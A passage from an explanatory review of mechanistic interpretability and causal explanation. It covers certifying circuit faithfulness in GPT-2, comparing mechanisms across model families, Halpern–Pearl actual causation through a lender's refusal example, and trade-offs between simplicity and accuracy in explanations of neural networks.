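That guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the result and stop when they like it. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. One version works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against a proposed value of the average. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5 per cent. Researchers can therefore reject any value against which the gambler reaches £20. When the scores vary little, this method often needs far fewer tests than a simpler interval.

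Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the GPT-2 task with Mary and John. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returned when the circuit's activations were restored.

| Circuit | Average recovery | Tests needed to certify at least 90% | Tests needed to certify at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 13 heads | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

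Both circuits pass, so the guarantee does not determine whether the explanation should include three heads or thirteen. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimating a chosen quantity, but not that of identifying the right causal structure.

The choice of interventions also matters. In a test on handwritten digits, Asiaee reduced a layer of 512 neurons to 256 and swapped some of their values between images. The best small network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Applying a certificate for the milder test to the harsher one would be misleading.

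### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers might avoid some of these problems by asking only whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026) do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, without first describing how either network works. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. If they always are, for both networks, the pair scores 0. If they are only half the time, the pair scores 1, because the comparison does not distinguish the networks.

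They calibrated the score on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

On the task with Mary and John, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a much larger one.

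The method still leaves the problem of rival circuits. To make variants, Sun and Toneva have to know which parts lie outside the circuit, and that depends on which circuit they accept. Models in the same family also share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The calibration eases this second concern because the networks for each algorithm had different designs, but those networks were built to contain a known algorithm.

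### When one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. In the two-path network, a researcher who wants to turn the output on can use either a or b.

Turning the output off or monitoring it requires knowing about both a and b. If a safety team watched only a, an edit could disable that path while b continued to produce the behaviour. Wang and Veitch similarly argue that a team could monitor truthfulness through a few heads only if those heads were unique or at least necessary.

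Favoring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they see no good reason to reject a different explanation merely because it has one more neuron. For people who need a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests based on causal abstraction, which would require a causal reason for leaving out any part of the network.

Such a requirement would resolve the two-path case. An explanation that named only a would fail because it would leave out b, which can produce the output by itself. The two apparent rivals would have to be combined into one explanation, "either a or b." Two algorithms that assign different meanings to the same neurons are harder to combine. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

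## Whether a correct causal model is already an explanation

A neural network's code is a complete causal model of the network. People can use it to answer every "what if" question that Woodward's account requires of an explanation, but they learn almost nothing from reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) remark in *Evaluating Explanations* that without a preference for simplicity, it is unclear why anyone would want a complicated abstraction of a network, since the network is already a causal model.

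Some authors hold that a causal model of a system is enough to explain it. They could argue that a network's code explains the network, even if people fail to follow the explanation. However, most people who ask "why?" want a small part of the causal model, and someone has to decide which part.

### Two grounds for refusal

The difficulty arises even in a causal model that is easy to understand. Suppose a lender's program refuses everyone whose income is below £20,000 and everyone who has missed a payment in the past year. Let L be 1 for a low income, M be 1 for a missed payment, and R be 1 for a refusal. The whole program is then R = max(L, M).

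Ann has a low income and has missed a payment, and the program refuses her. Neither a higher income nor a clean payment record would have helped on its own. If a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, neither fact caused the refusal.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, use a broader definition of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

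- X = x and the outcome both happened.
- There is some setting of other variables at which changing X removes the outcome. With X at its actual value, the outcome must occur at that setting, and must still occur if any of the other variables return to their actual values.
- No smaller part of X = x meets these conditions.

To test whether Ann's low income (L) is an actual cause of the refusal, we set her missed payment (M) to 0. The program then refuses her if L is 1 and accepts her if L is 0. If we keep L at 1 and return M to 1, it still refuses her, so her low income is an actual cause. The same reasoning shows that her missed payment is one too.

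*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened the second condition so that we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. M therefore has to stay at 1 or respond normally, and changing L alone makes no difference. Only the two facts together count as a cause, and each is part of that cause.

The answer also depends on how the program reaches its decision. Halpern's variations on a forest fire with two possible causes carry over to the loan:

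| How the program works | Causes under the earlier definition | Causes under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses if either ground applies | Each ground | Only the two together |
| It records "income only", "payment only" or "both", then refuses if it has recorded any of these | Each ground | Each ground |
| It checks income first, and checks payments only if income is high enough | Low income | Low income |

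In the second row, we can set L to 0 while holding "payment only" at its actual value, "no". The program then has no recorded ground for rejecting Ann and accepts her, so her income is a cause by itself. In the third row, the program never reaches the check for a missed payment.

All three programs make the same decision about every applicant. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition distinguishes between the programs, because someone who includes the intermediate steps in a model presumably cares about those steps. But then even a perfect record of a program's inputs and outputs may not be enough to determine what caused a particular decision.

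### What the hearer does not know

A cause is not always worth mentioning. Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to the situations the hearer considers possible. The outcome must occur in all of them. The proposed explanation must be a cause in every one of those situations where it is true, and must contain nothing superfluous. It must also be true in some of the situations and false in others, so that the hearer learns something from it.

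Suppose Ann knows the lender's rule and knows that the program refused her. What counts as an explanation then depends on what else she knows:

| What else Ann knows | What her file could show | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low income, a missed payment, or both | "Your income is too low" or "You missed a payment" |
| Her income is too low | Low income, or both | "You missed a payment" |
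| Both facts | Both | None |

If Ann knew the facts about herself but not the rule, she would need to hear the rule. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a man with lung cancer who had worked with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job needs to learn that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows asbestos causes cancer needs to learn about his job.

Watson similarly argues that a good explanation is a process of questions and answers with the user, and that methods wrongly treat it as a finished product. In Ann's case, each answer rules out some of the possibilities in the table and changes which further information would explain the refusal.

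Many explanations are good without being certain. A trip to the Canary Islands explains Victoria's tan only if the weather there was sunny. If the chance of that is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl call the trip a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. They measure explanatory power separately. Oxygen may be a cause of a forest fire in nearly every possible case, but it has little explanatory power because learning that it was present hardly makes a fire more likely. More detailed explanations usually have more explanatory power but are less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl know of no obvious way to balance the two.

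Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an engineer who has a neural network's code and input already knows why the network gave its output, because the engineer considers only one situation possible and no fact can be new. This is plainly wrong for a language model. The error comes from assuming that people see all the consequences of what they know. The engineer lacks a description simple enough to reason with, which a theory about missing facts can't provide.

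### Explanations as guides to action

Ann may also want to know what to do next. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, distinguishes three notions of explanation by the actions they can guide:

| Notion | What it requires | In Ann's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanation | Facts that guarantee the outcome, provided nobody interferes with certain named variables | Low income, or the missed payment |
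| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the facts that guarantees a different outcome, given whatever else stays fixed | A higher income together with a clean payment record |
| Actual cause | Part of a concise sufficient explanation, where some other value would not have explained the outcome as well or better | Low income, or the missed payment |

Ann needs the counterfactual explanation if she wants the loan. Identifying an actual cause answers a different question, as Beckers shows with the example of an employer who rejects an applicant if either of two managers objects. Billy objects to all religious applicants and Cindy to all others. Changing an applicant's religion never changes the decision, so the process would pass a fairness test that looks only for such changes. Religion is still an actual cause of each rejection, acting through Billy or Cindy.

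A sufficient explanation need not contain an actual cause. Suppose a fire sets off the sprinklers, which save the building. If the sprinklers work, the fire guarantees that the building survives. But without a fire, the building would survive whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire is not an actual cause of its survival.

Beckers also wants explanations to name the variables that people must leave alone. In the earlier recourse example, a raise of $10,000 was enough to get a loan because the applicant's savings would grow too. An applicant who heard only about the raise might spend the savings and be refused again.

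Many methods avoid these complications by assuming that no input affects another. Beckers proves that several of the distinctions then disappear. For instance, every part of a concise sufficient explanation becomes an actual cause. But the distinction between actual causes and counterfactual explanations can remain, as in Ann's case, where the two inputs are independent. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model of the world, which a lender is unlikely to have.

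### Predicting new behaviour

These definitions select facts from a causal model whose variables people already understand. If applied directly to a language model's code, they would produce a list of activations. Researchers therefore look for a simpler algorithm that the network carries out, but Geiger and colleagues argue that finding one may still explain little.

They think a match between interventions is enough if someone wants to understand one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time. But people almost never want only that. They see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training. The task may also be too open-ended for anyone to list all its cases.

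For example, a child may use pictures of shapes and faces to learn the task with two pairs of objects. If the child first compares the objects within each pair, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the child had learned to recognise sameness only among certain objects. Similarly, an algorithm matched to a network should predict how the network handles objects that weren't used in the matching.

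Geiger and colleagues think this is more likely to work if the algorithm's variables correspond to quantities the network uses. This is a reason to distrust contrived alignment maps even if they satisfy the definition of carrying out an algorithm.

### A test on altered tasks

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables help predict when a model will be right. They used Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including completing sentences with the right name and judging whether a price lies within a range. They altered each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as translating names or changing the currency format. The model's accuracy fell on all ten altered versions, in one case from 98 to 71 per cent.

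Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses distributed alignment search to locate a given algorithm's variables in the model. In the name task, the researchers copy the state of the variable that records which name is repeated from a new prompt into runs on ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model then outputs the names the algorithm predicts, it probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer to that prompt is probably right.

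They compared this with two kinds of method that use no causal knowledge. One uses the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gives its own answer. The other trains a probe to predict correctness from activations at a standard place, such as the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

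| Altered task | Best confidence score | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a name, another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

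Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered versions and improved the average score by about 14 per cent over earlier methods. On the original tasks its advantage was less consistent. For price ranges, the probe on the last token scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91.

Counterfactual simulation also had more information, since it needs a hypothesised algorithm and several extra runs for each prediction. Training the same kind of probe in different places is a fairer test of the causal variables. Averaged over the ten altered versions, probes scored 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 on the last token and 0.68 on parts of the state outside the causal variables. The location therefore matters, though less than it appears to in the table.

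### Causal or only useful

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. Their results support this as a general tendency, but a feature can predict behavior without the model using it, and a feature the model does use can be a poor predictor.

A feature can predict behaviour without causing it. A falling barometer predicts rain, but Halpern and Pearl give it no explanatory power because raising the reading would not stop the rain. The model's confidence similarly predicted correctness fairly well on several tasks, but "the model was unsure" does not describe how the model reached its answer.

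A variable can also have a strong causal effect but be a poor predictor of whether the model's answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found that features with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better, until IIA came close to 1. Some features in early layers had a high IIA but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, if a student always copies down an exam question correctly, the copy affects the answer but doesn't help predict whether the answer is right.

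Success on new inputs does not rule out a false explanation either. The parasite feature that let a text's topic control its sentiment also worked on words that Sutter and colleagues had not used in training. So a prediction test can show that a map fits only the examples used to build it, but it cannot prove that the network uses the variable identified by the map. Researchers still need other tests for that, such as removing the variable. Huang and colleagues changed only the inputs, so their results do not show whether the same variables would predict behaviour after further training.

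### Simplicity and its costs

Another answer is that a causal model becomes an explanation when it is simple enough for its audience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation of a network's internals must describe a chain of causes inside the network and make testable predictions. In their framework, researchers then choose between valid explanations by their "virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

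They consider three virtues especially important:

- **Simplicity:** this could mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation. These measures may rank explanations differently.
- **Fruitfulness:** the explanation fits data that were not available when someone proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary:** no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. Formally, the explanation is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity.

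Under the last of these, a researcher may add an exception to an algorithm only if the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuits do well on accuracy but poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain each task separately and pay little attention to how circuits relate. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity.

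*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off by description length. The total length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a simple rule takes 50 bits and misdescribes a network on a random 1 per cent of inputs, while a detailed rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the simple rule takes −0.01·log₂(0.01) − 0.99·log₂(0.99), or about 0.081 bits, per input.

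| Rule | Total for 10,000 inputs | Total for 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 858 bits | About 80,800 bits |
| Detailed | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

For the same network, the simple rule is better for the smaller set and the detailed rule for the larger one. Gauderis and colleagues choose the simplest explanation that meets a minimum level of faithfulness set by the user, rather than simply minimising this total. They can do this because researchers have the network's exact code. Raising the minimum from 98 to 99.9 per cent agreement would change the choice here from the simple rule to the detailed one.

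They also require an explanation to be faithful to each part of the network it describes, since two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. They accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and ability, so they use the complexity of the network's structure as a measurable substitute. They then derive a condition under which simplifying that structure also guarantees shorter explanations.

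A short description can still be hard to understand. Compressing a network's code into a smaller file shortens the description but doesn't help anyone understand the network. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes the related claim that understanding produces compression but is not the same as compression. It attributes people's preference for especially simple accounts partly to the social functions of understanding.

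Geiger and colleagues suggest that an explanation's simplicity can be evidence about what a network does, as well as a help to the audience, because people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour compact solutions. Researchers have also seen networks gradually replace memorised answers with general methods during training. A simple algorithm may therefore predict what a network will do next better than a more complicated one that fits its present behaviour more closely.

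This is the best argument for sometimes preferring a less accurate abstraction. In the earlier example of a network that misjudges one pair of objects, an algorithm with an exception for that pair fits best. But if further training corrects the mistake, the simpler algorithm will have predicted the change and the exception will be wrong. The argument depends on the network moving towards the simpler algorithm, which researchers would have to check in each case.

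The simpler algorithm can also leave out what someone needs to know. A psychologist studying how the network usually compares objects can ignore one wrong answer, but an engineer deciding whether the network is safe to use may care more about that answer than about all the others.
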